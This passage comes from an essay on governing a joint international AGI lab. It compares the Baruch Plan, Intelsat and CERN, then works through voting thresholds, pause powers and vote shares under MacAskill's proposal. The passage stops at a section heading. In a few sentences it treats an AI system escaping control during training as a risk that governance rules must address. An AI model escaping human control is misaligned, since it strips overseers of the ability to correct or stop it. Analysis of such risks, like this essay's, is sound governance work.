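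The Soviets also had reason to expect defeat in any vote. On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining, according to a chronology in the Eisenhower Library. The Commission recommended that no government be able to veto the control agency's work. Because the Soviet Union was in a permanent minority, majority voting would have given its opponents control of its nuclear programme.

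The Soviet Union later moved some way towards the American position. A 1949 New Zealand government report (National Library of New Zealand) records its offer to let the weapons ban and the control system take effect at the same time. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb that year, ending the American monopoly, which had been the main thing on offer. In January 1952 the General Assembly replaced the Atomic Energy Commission with a Disarmament Commission. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957 with far weaker powers. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests, based on this history, that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

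Better rules might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), attributes the plan's failure to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Another, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent.

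Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. In their view, that treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the weapons. If the same holds for AI, a country with a clear lead will find it hard to persuade its main competitor to join a lab on the leader's terms. Zaidi and Dafoe find more reason for hope in the few years after 1944, when the shock of the bomb led governments to seriously discuss ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

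### Intelsat: an American majority with limits

The US could have built communications satellites alone. It had a long technical lead, and in 1962 Congress passed a law creating Comsat, a private company that later raised $200 million from investors. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes the decision to share control to the Cold War. Washington wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network only for rich countries. Imposing a system alone would have been poor propaganda. The US also needed other countries to set aside radio frequencies and accept ground stations on their land.

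The founders signed an interim agreement in August 1964. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each member a quota, which was its percentage share of the costs, satellite ownership and votes. The negotiators based quotas on each country's expected use, which they estimated from telephone traffic. They counted long-distance domestic calls as well as international ones, which raised the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

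The US received 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (Forethought's history puts the American share at 60.1%, but the treaty's annex lists 61.0%.) The fifteen European members, including those three, had 30.5% in total, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%. The governing committee had to seek unanimity first, but if it could not agree, a simple majority of votes decided ordinary matters. The US could therefore win those decisions alone, although it could not hold a meeting alone.

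On fourteen important matters, including the choice of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches and the terms for new members, a proposal needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote. The US had 61%, so the threshold was 73.5%. The other members had 39% together, so a proposal needed support from both the US and some of them. The European members could block a proposal if they all opposed it, because Canada, Australia and Japan could add only 8.5 points to the US vote.

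However, this protection expired after 60 days on some of the most urgent questions. If the committee had still not decided on the type of satellite, or on the budgets, contracts and launches needed for the first global network, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so Europe could delay such a decision for two months but could not stop it. The US had insisted on bringing the three into the talks as a counterweight to the Europeans, who negotiated as a bloc.

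The agreement also capped new members' combined share of the votes at 17%, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6%. At that point, the US could have won important votes without any of its original allies, because the newcomers' 17% would have more than covered the 12.5 points it needed from other members. The arrival of new members thus weakened the influence the original partners had when they acted together.

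In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, so few cases show directly what the smaller members could achieve when the United States opposed them. The voting rules could still have influenced these decisions, because members who know how a vote would go have less reason to call one.

### Comsat as voter and manager

Comsat signed the agreement for the US and cast the country's 61% of the votes. The agreement also made Comsat the manager, responsible for designing, building and operating the satellites under the committee's policies. A company with private shareholders therefore ran the system and held a majority of the votes on the committee that supervised it. The US president appointed only three of Comsat's fifteen directors. Telecommunications companies and the public shareholders chose six each.

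The partners obtained some protection in return. Comsat needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000, and it had to give any member's representative the information they needed to do their job. Members could nominate technicians to help assess designs. Contracts went to the best offer, but if two offers were equal in quality, price and delivery, the work was to go to member countries roughly in line with their quotas. For the shared system, members could also use inventions from the jointly funded work without paying royalties.

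These provisions let the partners check on Comsat's work and learn from it, but the partners could not replace Comsat because the treaty named the company. MacAskill's proposed AI lab would similarly combine private developers with an American majority.

### How the United States gave up its majority

The interim agreement set a timetable for its replacement. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the US then had three months to call a conference. The parties hoped to have new rules in force by 1970, but three rounds of conferences lasted until 1971. A compromise from Japan and Australia helped break the deadlock, and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. Because the old rules applied until then, the delay extended the American majority by three years.

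The US could have vetoed the agreement that ended its majority in INTELSAT, but it chose not to. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the new rules needed approval from two thirds of the member states, including holders of two thirds of the quotas. The US held more than half of the quotas, so the rules could not pass without it.

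| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on the governing body | In proportion to quota | In proportion to use, at most 40% for any member |
| US voting share | 61% at first, never below about 50.6% | At most 40% |
| Important decisions | Largest member's vote plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 on some matters after 60 days | Two thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
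| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own director general |
| Separate systems | Regional systems not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

The permanent rules put a Board of Governors with about twenty members in charge of daily business. If a country's use of the satellites entitled it to more than 40% of the votes, the board divided the excess equally among the other governors. If the US had 40%, it could win a vote only with the support of at least three other governors who together had nearly 27%.

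The US also lost its guaranteed veto. The other governors held 60% of the vote, which was short of the two thirds needed to pass a proposal. But a proposal could also pass if all but three governors supported it, regardless of the supporters' share of the vote. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could therefore overrule the US and two allies. To be sure of blocking a decision, the US needed three other governors on its side.

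Each member state had one vote in a separate Assembly of Parties, which decided substantive matters by a two-thirds majority. The Assembly could confirm or reject the board's choice of director general, but on general policy it mostly made recommendations. The agreement barred each body from interfering with the other's powers, so small states could not use their numbers in the Assembly to take over the board's work.

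The rule with the greatest long-term effect now let members set up separate satellite systems after consulting Intelsat, although the treaty still referred to a single global system. If the proposed system was international, the Assembly had six months to assess whether it was technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether it would do Intelsat significant economic harm, but its findings were only recommendations. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

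Forethought argues that the US accepted this decline from the start to get a quick agreement. American negotiators expected Europe to catch up technically and bargain harder later, so they tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. They also cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. The US wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with cheaper ground stations, because these would serve developing countries. AT&T had been working on a different type. After Intelsat had chosen geostationary satellites and, in 1969, achieved global coverage, control mattered less to the US.

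### Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

Forethought itself lists several differences between Intelsat and a joint AI lab. AGI would matter far more to armed forces than civilian satellites did. Intelsat could leave military communications to separate national systems, but American export rules still made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information. A joint AI lab could not separate military from civilian work so easily, because the same model might help design both medicines and weapons. By the 1960s, governments had also managed telecommunications for half a century, whereas companies lead AI development.

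The allies also have more to bargain with now than Europe had in 1964. The US could build satellites without its allies, but its AI companies depend on chips from TSMC in Taiwan and on chip-making machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The allies' stronger position might slow the negotiations, since Europe's weakness was part of the reason the 1964 negotiations went so quickly.

The most serious difference is that a lead in AI might grow over time. The US agreed to give up control of Intelsat later because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink anyway. Forethought acknowledges that the US might be less willing to make that trade if its lead in AI were growing, and an intelligence explosion during the interim period would be the extreme case. In 1969 the US still had a majority on the satellite committee, but it also needed other countries' ground stations and customers. A country that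 controlled a lab with a decisive strategic advantage might need nothing from its partners by the time it had to renegotiate. Intelsat is evidence that a dominant state will honour a promise to renegotiate while it still benefits from its partners' cooperation, but it provides no evidence about what the state would do once it stopped benefiting.

### CERN: one vote per country

CERN has a much simpler rule, according to Chatham House: each member state has one vote on the governing Council, and a simple majority settles most questions. Two delegates share each state's vote, one representing the government and the other the country's scientists. Contributions depend on the size of each country's economy, so Germany pays many times more than Bulgaria, but their votes count equally.

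Some decisions at CERN need the support of two thirds of all members. Its original convention, in Tractatenblad (1953), the Dutch treaty series, required this for any supplementary programme, meaning a project beyond the basic one that all members fund. The same majority can move CERN's headquarters from Geneva to another of its laboratories. The Council, which sets policy and approves programmes, also appoints the Director-General by a two-thirds majority to run the laboratory and its staff.

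CERN's Council takes scientific advice from the Scientific Policy Committee, whose members it picks for their standing as scientists and not to represent their countries. A separate Finance Committee represents the member states. The scientists can therefore advise against an expensive machine without having to represent a government that wants the building contracts. Their role is only advisory, and the national delegates on the Council decide by vote.

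CERN's convention, as printed in UK Treaty Series (1960), also ties voting to payment. A state may not vote on a supplementary programme unless it pays towards the programme or has helped pay for the facilities involved. A country can thus stay in CERN without joining a costly project, but it can't direct one that others are paying for. A state loses its vote entirely if its unpaid contributions exceed what it owes for the current and previous years, unless two thirds of the members let it keep voting.

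Chatham House credits this structure with protecting CERN from domination by one member or by companies. It cites the Council's decision in March 2022 to suspend Russia's observer status after the invasion of Ukraine, which shows that the Council could act quickly against a powerful country. But as an observer, Russia had no vote and no share in the laboratory's ownership, so suspending a full member would have been a harder test.

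### Why open physics was easier to share

CERN avoids the problems that defeated the atomic plan because its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* confines it to pure science and closely related research, and excludes work for military requirements. CERN must also publish its results or make them generally available, so countries that lose a vote or never joined can read the same papers as the countries that won. Nobody can use a majority on the Council to gain a lead in weapons, which makes it much easier for a large state to accept the same vote as a small one.

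States could safely give CERN other freedoms for the same reason. It writes its own staff, financial and safety rules, and CERN (2017) lists immunity from national courts for the organisation and its personnel. This immunity helps a physics laboratory stay independent of its host. In a lab with secret model weights, it could also protect a spy, the danger Bostrom saw in an international staff.

An AI lab could copy CERN more closely if it studied only safety and published everything. Chatham House discusses a "CERN for AI" of this kind and finds that it would probably not have the most capable models. It would therefore depend on companies for access to theirs, and researchers might not want to work behind the frontier. A lab with exclusive rights would have the most capable models, but it would have to keep them secret, and would lose the openness that allowed CERN's members to treat one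 another as equals.

*An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which Forethought describes as an informal survey, reports that about 45% of several hundred organisations founded since 1944 used majority voting. Smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. This is a reason to doubt that governments would accept CERN's voting rules for a lab whose products had military value.

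### Starting small

Intelsat's founders took only two years to reach agreement, partly because they left most of the world out. The US decided against negotiating through the UN, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand equal votes. The interim agreement needed only two governments' signatures to enter into force, and it did so on the day it opened for signature. Other countries joined later, on terms the committee set. The atomic plan, by contrast, needed the Soviet Union, its most reluctant participant, from the start, because an Authority without the Soviet Union could not have controlled Soviet uranium.

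The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat later too, but in 1971 it founded a rival, Intersputnik. Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement* offered members free use of Soviet satellite channels until the end of 1973. Intersputnik stayed small and did Intelsat little harm. A small group of founders could perhaps set up a joint AI lab just as quickly, but a capable rival would make it dangerous for the lab to pause development.

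### Replacing the first rules

Both American plans asked other countries to accept an unequal arrangement at first in return for a fairer one later. Intelsat's partners accepted and the Soviet Union did not, partly because Intelsat's partners were allies and had much less at stake. Intelsat's promise was also easier to check. Its agreement set dates for the report and the conference, and guaranteed that every party could help determine general policy under the new rules. Baruch said the Authority's charter should fix the stages, but he made American disarmament depend on a judgement that control was adequate, which countries could dispute for years.

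Even so, Intelsat missed its dates for replacing the interim rules with permanent ones. The agreement didn't penalise the delay, and it kept the interim rules in effect until they were replaced. A joint lab's founders could remove the largest member's incentive to stall by making its extra votes lapse on a set date, whether or not the parties had agreed on new rules. The largest member might then refuse to sign, as the US might have done in 1964 if Europe had asked for this.

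### Who leaves when outvoted

A state that expects to lose every vote will most likely refuse to join. The Soviet Union stayed out of the plan for international control of atomic energy, and the US stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after other countries refused to weight the votes. Members could easily leave Intelsat, the international satellite organization, by giving three months' notice and paying their share of existing commitments. The Republic of China, the government in Taiwan, left in 1976, and the People's Republic joined the following year. The US never left, even after it lost its majority. Rich members could build or use other systems while they remained in Intelsat, and by the end they no longer wanted to keep it as a public body.

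CERN's members can stay out of supplementary programmes they dislike. The members that left CERN altogether, Yugoslavia in 1961 and Spain in 1969, did so over money, and Spain returned in 1983. Neither departure threatened the other members.

A lab with exclusive rights would remove these milder ways of disagreeing. An outvoted member could not build a competing system while still a member, and it could not opt out of a model the lab had decided to train. It would have to accept the decision or leave, and leaving would be worth most to a country that could resume frontier training by itself. The US could threaten to leave and train alone under almost any distribution of votes. The Netherlands' leverage would come instead from threatening to withhold the machines that make the lab's chips.

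## Which decisions need wide agreement, and which need speed?

The number of members that must agree to a decision should depend mainly on whether they could undo it later and how long they have to make it. A member that can't opt out of a shared AI system needs some protection against being outvoted, and requiring wide agreement provides it. But if a system starts to escape control, the lab can't wait for nine governments to negotiate.

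### What the lab would have to decide

MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, lists nine "major decisions": which company develops the AI, limits on the model specification, deployment, release of model weights, transfer of intellectual property, exclusion of would-be members, the standing of non-members, amendments, and enforcement. Members would also need a supermajority to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which ties developing stronger systems to better safeguards.

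The list omits starting and pausing a training run. A simple majority, which the US would hold, would decide both unless the scaling policy covered them. The table adds them and sorts all the decisions by reversibility and time.

| Decision | Could members undo it? | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Release model weights | No, because copies spread | Weeks or months |
| Start a frontier training run | They can stop it, but can't recall weights that have leaked | Months |
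| Deploy a model | They can withdraw it, but can't reverse what users did with it | Weeks |
| Set the model specification | Yes at first, perhaps not once the system is very powerful | Months |
| Transfer intellectual property | Rarely, because the recipient keeps the know-how | Months |
| Choose the developer | Yes, at a high cost | Months |
| Admit or exclude a member | They can admit a country later, but an expelled one keeps what it learned | Months |
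| Penalise a violator or change a non-member's standing | They can lift sanctions, but the target may have started a rival project | Days to months |
| Amend the treaty | Only if enough members agree to amend it again | Months or years |
| Pause a run or withdraw a model | Usually, with some loss of time | Hours or days |

For most decisions that can't be undone, members have weeks or months to talk. Pausing a training run is urgent, but it is also one of the easiest decisions to reverse, because the lab can save the run's state and continue from there. But withdrawing a model that helps run hospitals or power grids could itself do harm, and penalties may be both urgent and hard to take back.

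A supermajority rule favors whichever outcome follows a failed vote, so the treaty also has to choose that outcome. Under MacAskill's draft, members need a supermajority to keep out an applicant that offers to invest and obey the rules, so a divided board would let the applicant in. It would be safer to require a supermajority to admit applicants, because a country that was later expelled would still know the lab's secrets.

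Penalties could take effect by default. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), according to Forethought's survey of voting structures, arbitration rulings take effect unless members reject them by consensus. The same rule at a joint lab would prevent a violator's allies from blocking penalties, though it would also give the arbitrators a great deal of power.

### What a higher threshold costs

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, attribute the flaws of existing voting systems to the difficulty of making decisions efficiently while protecting each member's interests. In a passage that Forethought quotes, they explain that a higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach, because more states must agree, but reduces the harm from exploitation, because a majority can outvote fewer states.

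The difficulty of reaching agreement rises most steeply near unanimity. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter reproduced by Econlib, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explain why. When everyone must agree, each member can demand a large share of the gains in return for its consent, but if even a few members can stay out, the others can replace anyone who asks too much. In their example, a property owner who wants to depart from the zoning rules needs the consent of 80% of the neighbours, which is much easier to obtain than the consent of all of them.

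Forethought summarises a survey of about 1,000 delegates to international organisations, who thought that organisations solved problems less well when they decided by consensus. Even so, NATO requires unanimity, and the International Monetary Fund needs 85% of votes to change its members' quotas. The US alone can block such a change, and Forethought reports that the 85% rule is now holding up a redistribution of votes towards China and Europe. A similar rule could prevent a joint lab from changing its founders' shares of the vote.

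Members of many organisations can protect themselves by leaving. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those using majority or weighted voting than in those requiring unanimity. They interpret the clauses as insurance for weaker states. Few weak states could resume frontier training after leaving a joint lab, so the voting threshold would have to provide more of their protection.

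### Nine members who are each wrong one time in ten

Members with the same goals can still misjudge a risk. Suppose nine members vote on a dangerous training run, and each independently has a 10% chance of judging it safe. If any one member may start the run, it goes ahead unless all nine judge it correctly. The chance that all nine do is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so the lab starts the run 61% of the time. If six must agree, at least six have to make the same mistake, and the chance that the run goes ahead falls to 0.006%.

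The same members may also mistake a safe run for a dangerous one. If any one member can block a run, at least one will wrongly block a safe run 61% of the time. Under the six-of-nine rule, at least four members have to make that mistake to block it, which happens about 0.8% of the time.

| Members who must agree to start | Chance of starting a dangerous run | Chance of blocking a safe run |
|---|---|---|
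| 1 | 61% | Almost zero |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 5% |
| 8 | Almost zero | 23% |
| 9 | Almost zero | 61% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to start a dangerous run than to block a safe one. If safe and dangerous proposals are equally common, raising the threshold from five to six blocks nine safe runs for each dangerous one it prevents, so it is worthwhile if a dangerous run is more than nine times as bad. Going from six to seven is worthwhile only if it is more than 729 times as bad. Someone who thinks a dangerous run could kill everyone might accept that ratio, but someone who expects accidents to be recoverable would not.

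*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the problem with letting any one member start. When several well-meaning actors can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and the more actors there are, the further from the truth that one is likely to be. In 1859, for example, the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two wild rabbits into Australia, which many other people could have done but hadn't. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

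Letting any one member block a decision causes the same problem in reverse, as vetoes do in the UN Security Council. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a majority vote among five actors does almost as well as a decision made with perfect knowledge. They also consider a state that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Excluding it might be fairer to those who accept the outcome, which is a reason to deny a vote to any member of a joint lab that keeps its own frontier project.

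*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that institutions already keep the curse under control in many fields. A chemist can send a promising but doubtful drug candidate on to trials because the trials will check for side effects. Armstrong makes an exception for future AI, a new and under-regulated technology with a small chance of extreme harm. A joint lab could add the later checks that AI lacks, and small experiments would then need few votes to go ahead. But later checks can't help if a system escapes during training.

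Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents and mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress, and a forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone more broadly. The mavericks' successes are a better argument for freedom in ordinary research, where a failed idea does little damage, than for letting one government start a frontier training run.

### Mistakes that members share

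Voters often make the same mistakes even if they never speak to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret ballots don't make votes statistically independent, because voters rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods. If a witness lies convincingly, the whole jury may be wrong together. Kaniovski (2008) proves that this kind of positive correlation makes a jury less reliable, and that adding jurors can reduce its reliability further until it reaches a certain size.

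Five of the nine founders in MacAskill's design already share intelligence. Suppose these five always reach the same judgement, which is wrong 10% of the time, while the other four still err independently. A dangerous run then gets six votes if the five are wrong and at least one of the other four is wrong. The chance of this is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁴), or 3.4%, more than 500 times the earlier figure. The chance of blocking a safe run rises from 0.8% to 10%, because the other four can't reach six votes without the five.

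Requiring more votes can't remove a risk that all members share, such as their leaders all turning authoritarian at once or their all relying on the same flawed evidence. If all nine members rely on one safety test that wrongly passes dangerous models 2% of the time, even a unanimous vote can't bring the risk of approving one below 2%. The lab could reduce that risk more by adding a second test, run by a separate team using different methods, than by adding a tenth member who reads the first team's report.

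Sharing information lets members correct errors that others have noticed. To keep their judgments independent as well, members could record their own assessments before seeing anyone else's, then discuss them. But some findings may be too dangerous to share with all nine members, such as a method a model has discovered for building a weapon.

### Few may stop, many must agree to proceed

In a single vote, a power to stop and a threshold for starting are the same thing: if any four of nine members can stop a run, six must agree to it. The two powers differ only over time, because members can end a pause but can't undo a catastrophe. A few members could therefore have the power to stop work briefly, while many would have to agree before it started or resumed. For nine members, the rule might be:

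- Six must agree before the lab starts a frontier run, deploys a new model or releases weights.
- Any two can pause a run for two weeks while all nine examine the evidence.
- Six must agree to resume it.

If each member independently has a 10% chance of wrongly voting to pause a safe run, and a pause requires two votes, the lab would wrongly pause about 23% of safe runs. With two-week pauses, the average delay would be about three days per safe run. If one member could order a pause alone, the lab would wrongly pause 61% of safe runs, and the average delay would be almost nine days.

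The power to pause is most useful when members make the same mistakes. In the example with the group of five, the lab starts a dangerous run 3.4% of the time. In about 99% of those cases, at least two of the other four members have correctly judged it dangerous, so they could pause the run and would have two weeks to persuade the rest.

Some emergencies would leave no time to reach even two governments. Buchanan and Tullock observe that letting one person decide takes less time and effort than any other rule, but that nobody should accept it if that person's decisions might seriously harm them. A duty officer whose only power was to pause a training run for a day or two could do the members little harm.

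Voting theory supports requiring more than a simple majority for irreversible decisions. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, model a large, polarised electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to leave a union permanently or stay and be able to vote again. Under a simple majority, voters choose to leave too easily. One reason is that if they expect the leavers to win soon, they see little point in voting to stay. Members of a joint lab might likewise stop opposing a dangerous training run if they expected the others to approve it soon. Moldovanu and Rosar also find that setting the threshold too low can do far more harm than setting it too high.

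They suggest that staying should also become final if it wins by a large enough margin. A joint lab could adapt this idea to stop its managers from proposing the same run every month until it passed. If a proposal lost heavily, the managers would need new evidence before proposing it again.

Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, calculate the best threshold for voters who can adopt a project now or wait until they know more about how it will affect them. Under a simple majority, people who would lose from a good project today vote against it, hoping it will pass later when they might gain, and people who would gain from a bad project vote for it while they can. A higher threshold discourages both kinds of vote. If winners and losers are equally common and projects are spread uniformly from bad to good, the best rule requires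 between 64% and two thirds of the votes, which is six votes in a group of nine.

Messner and Polborn find that a supermajority is still best when voters can cancel the project later, but in their model cancelling also takes a supermajority, which conflicts with part of the asymmetric rule. Their voters disagree about who gains, and a high threshold makes them weigh a project's long-term value instead of their own gain this year. Choosing a developer is similar, because a company that must invest for years needs to know its contract will last. A dangerous training run could harm every member, so members have much less reason to make it hard to stop.

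### Vetoes as bargaining chips

A government may also vote against a run it believes is safe in order to bargain for something else, such as cheaper access to the models or a data centre on its territory. If every member had a veto, any of them could do this alone. Under the six-of-nine rule, four would have to hold out together, and the other five could win the vote by making one of the four an offer.

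States have sometimes bypassed holdouts. Forethought quotes an account of how the WTO replaced an earlier trade agreement, the GATT. When some GATT members resisted new commitments, the major trading powers withdrew and founded the WTO under a new treaty. The others had to accept the commitments or lose the benefits of trading with those powers. The largest members of a joint lab could likewise threaten to leave and form a new one, so a small country's veto may give it less power than the lab's rules suggest.

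Two members could also misuse the power to pause by ordering one pause after another. To prevent this, the treaty could let each member join only one pause a year. Nine members could then order at most four pauses a year, or eight weeks in total. That is still more than a quarter of the seven-month American lead that Finke cites. The limit could leave a member unable to join a pause in a real emergency because it had already used its turn, so the treaty might restore that turn if the earlier pause had uncovered a genuine fault.

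Intelsat's founders dealt with delay by lowering the voting threshold for some decisions after 60 days. A joint lab could do the same when choosing between suppliers. But if the threshold for releasing model weights also fell over time, members who wanted a release could wait out an objection instead of answering it.

### Stopping while an outsider advances

A pause is fully reversible only while the lab keeps its lead, because a vote to resume can't restore that lead once an outsider has overtaken the lab.

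Suppose the lab's next system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and pausing for a month of safety work would reduce this to 8%. An outsider's system would have a 30% chance. If the pause creates a 5% chance that the outsider finishes first, the total risk after pausing is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 30%, or 9.1%, so the pause is worthwhile. If the chance that the outsider finishes first is 20%, the total is 12.4%, and the lab should continue without pausing. With these invented numbers, the pause is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 9%.

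The case for letting a few members stop a run therefore weakens as the pause gets longer or the lead gets shorter. A two-week pause would rarely decide a race, but four members who refused to resume could keep the lab idle until it lost its lead. One remedy is to let five of the nine members restart the run after 90 days. By the earlier calculation, this would raise the chance of wrongly proceeding from 0.006% to 0.09%, if members' errors were independent. The rule would have to count members rather than weighted votes, because otherwise the US could restart the run alone.

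Members would also have to agree on how close the outsider was. They would have a reason to exaggerate its progress if they wanted to resume, or to play it down if they wanted to keep the pause. All nine members would probably rely on the same few intelligence reports, so a single bad estimate could mislead them all.

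## How should votes be divided among the member states?

Counting votes and counting members can give opposite results when one member holds most of the votes. MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" uses both counts. The US would have a majority of the votes, enough to decide most questions, but the most important ones would also need the approval of several other founding members. How much this restrains the US depends on details MacAskill leaves open, such as who buys the lab's shares.

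### Nine founders and their shares

In the plan, which Forethought published, each member invests in the lab, and its share of the equity determines its share of the votes. MacAskill divides the equity into four parts:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would hold 15% between them.
- Countries in good standing, meaning those that have agreed to stop training frontier models, would receive 10%.
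- Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, which the lab would sell in stages to pay for successive training runs.

Companies and individuals would receive profits but no votes. A simple majority of the votes would settle most matters. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the approval of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

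Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are America's intelligence partners, and the other four are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan is also essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan could buy shares later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization. China could buy shares too, but it would not be a founder because the US would presumably refuse to allow that. MacAskill concedes that this group is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any real international control over AGI.

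Every country that provided more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the governing board. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, each would hold just under 1.9% and get a seat. But if they split it according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold only about 0.2% and get no seat. The Netherlands, whose chip-making machines the lab could hardly do without, would be close to the 1% threshold. MacAskill doesn't explain how a founder without a seat would give or refuse its approval.

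### Why the United States would get a majority

The main reason for the 52% is feasibility. The US dominates AI, and without a joint lab it would probably dominate AGI development through its own companies or a national project. MacAskill assumes that the lab needs the US and that the US would not accept less influence. A single majority holder could also make routine decisions quickly. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an international project could deliver most of its benefits if other countries had meaningful influence over fairly few decisions and the US made the rest.

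In return for a share of control, US allies would pay part of the cost, contribute researchers and give the lab priority access to scarce chips. Some American researchers who would refuse to work on a purely national project might also join.

The allies could also apply pressure by withholding chip-making machines or selling them to China, barring their citizens from working on American AI projects, or closing their markets to American AI products. Or they could start a rival project, as European countries did when they founded Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill suggests that the smaller democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington.

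MacAskill thinks these threats don't need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the US. By the same reasoning, more credible threats might win the allies more than 15%. How much the allies would risk depends on what leaders expect from AI. If leaders think it will matter about as much as electricity did, which MacAskill considers more likely, the allies have little reason to risk a trade war over votes in the lab. If leaders expect an intelligence explosion, the allies might risk much more to avoid losing all influence, but the US would also have more reason to keep control.

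The US has accepted a small share of the votes in at least one large technology project, ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union is building with the US, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. According to Forethought's survey of voting structures, the EU has about 46% of the votes and the other six members have about 9% each. Many important matters, including the budget, new members and amendments, require unanimity, so the US and China can each veto them. But fusion research was unlikely to give the EU power over the other members, so ITER is weak evidence that the US would accept a similar share in an AGI lab.

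### When the US could decide alone

On ordinary matters, the US would win every vote, because the other members would together hold only 48% even if they had all the remaining equity.

Major decisions, which require two-thirds of the votes, are more complicated because some equity carries no votes. If all equity carried votes, the US would need nearly 15 percentage points from other members to reach that threshold. The US and the eight other founders would together have 67%, barely above the required 66.7%. If a founder with more than a third of a percentage point voted against a proposal, the US would need votes from outside the founding group.

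If companies instead bought the whole 23%, only 77 points of equity would carry votes. The US would hold 52 of them, or 67.5%, enough to pass the vote threshold alone. The same would be true before the lab had sold any of these shares, if unsold shares carried no votes. In that case, the US would be strongest at the start, when members would probably choose the developer and set the first limits on the model specification.

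The 10% for countries in good standing might carry no votes either. MacAskill's draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for member countries, which suggests that non-members would receive only profits. If neither this 10% nor the 23% carried votes, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 67 percentage points, or 77.6% of the votes.

| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Share of all nine founders | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
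|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | 67% | 14.7 |
| All but the 10 for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% | 8 |
| All but the 23 for sale | 67.5% | 87% | None |
| Only the founders' 67 | 77.6% | 100% | None |

With 52 points, the US could meet the two-thirds vote threshold alone whenever 78 or fewer points carried votes. To prevent this, other governments would need to buy more than one of the 23 points on sale if countries in good standing could vote, and more than 11 if they could not.

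If the US could meet the vote threshold alone, only the need for the founders' approval would restrain it. The US would need support from five of the other eight founders. Its four intelligence partners would not be enough, so at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would also have to agree. Those last four countries could block any major decision if they voted together.

MacAskill includes this condition in the main proposal, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits it and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text, the US could often make major decisions alone, including amendments to the treaty and its voting rules. The omission may be a mistake, since MacAskill presents the treaty as spelling out the same proposal, but it would remove the plan's main constraint on American power.

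The treaty would also have to settle who decides whether a question is major. If the board decided this by an ordinary vote, the US could classify a disputed question as ordinary and then win the vote on it. Intelsat's permanent rules, as Forethought describes them, required a two-thirds majority to overrule the chairman on whether a matter was procedural or substantive. In a joint lab, any four founders could have the right to classify a question as major, the same number needed to block it.

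### Vote share and voting power

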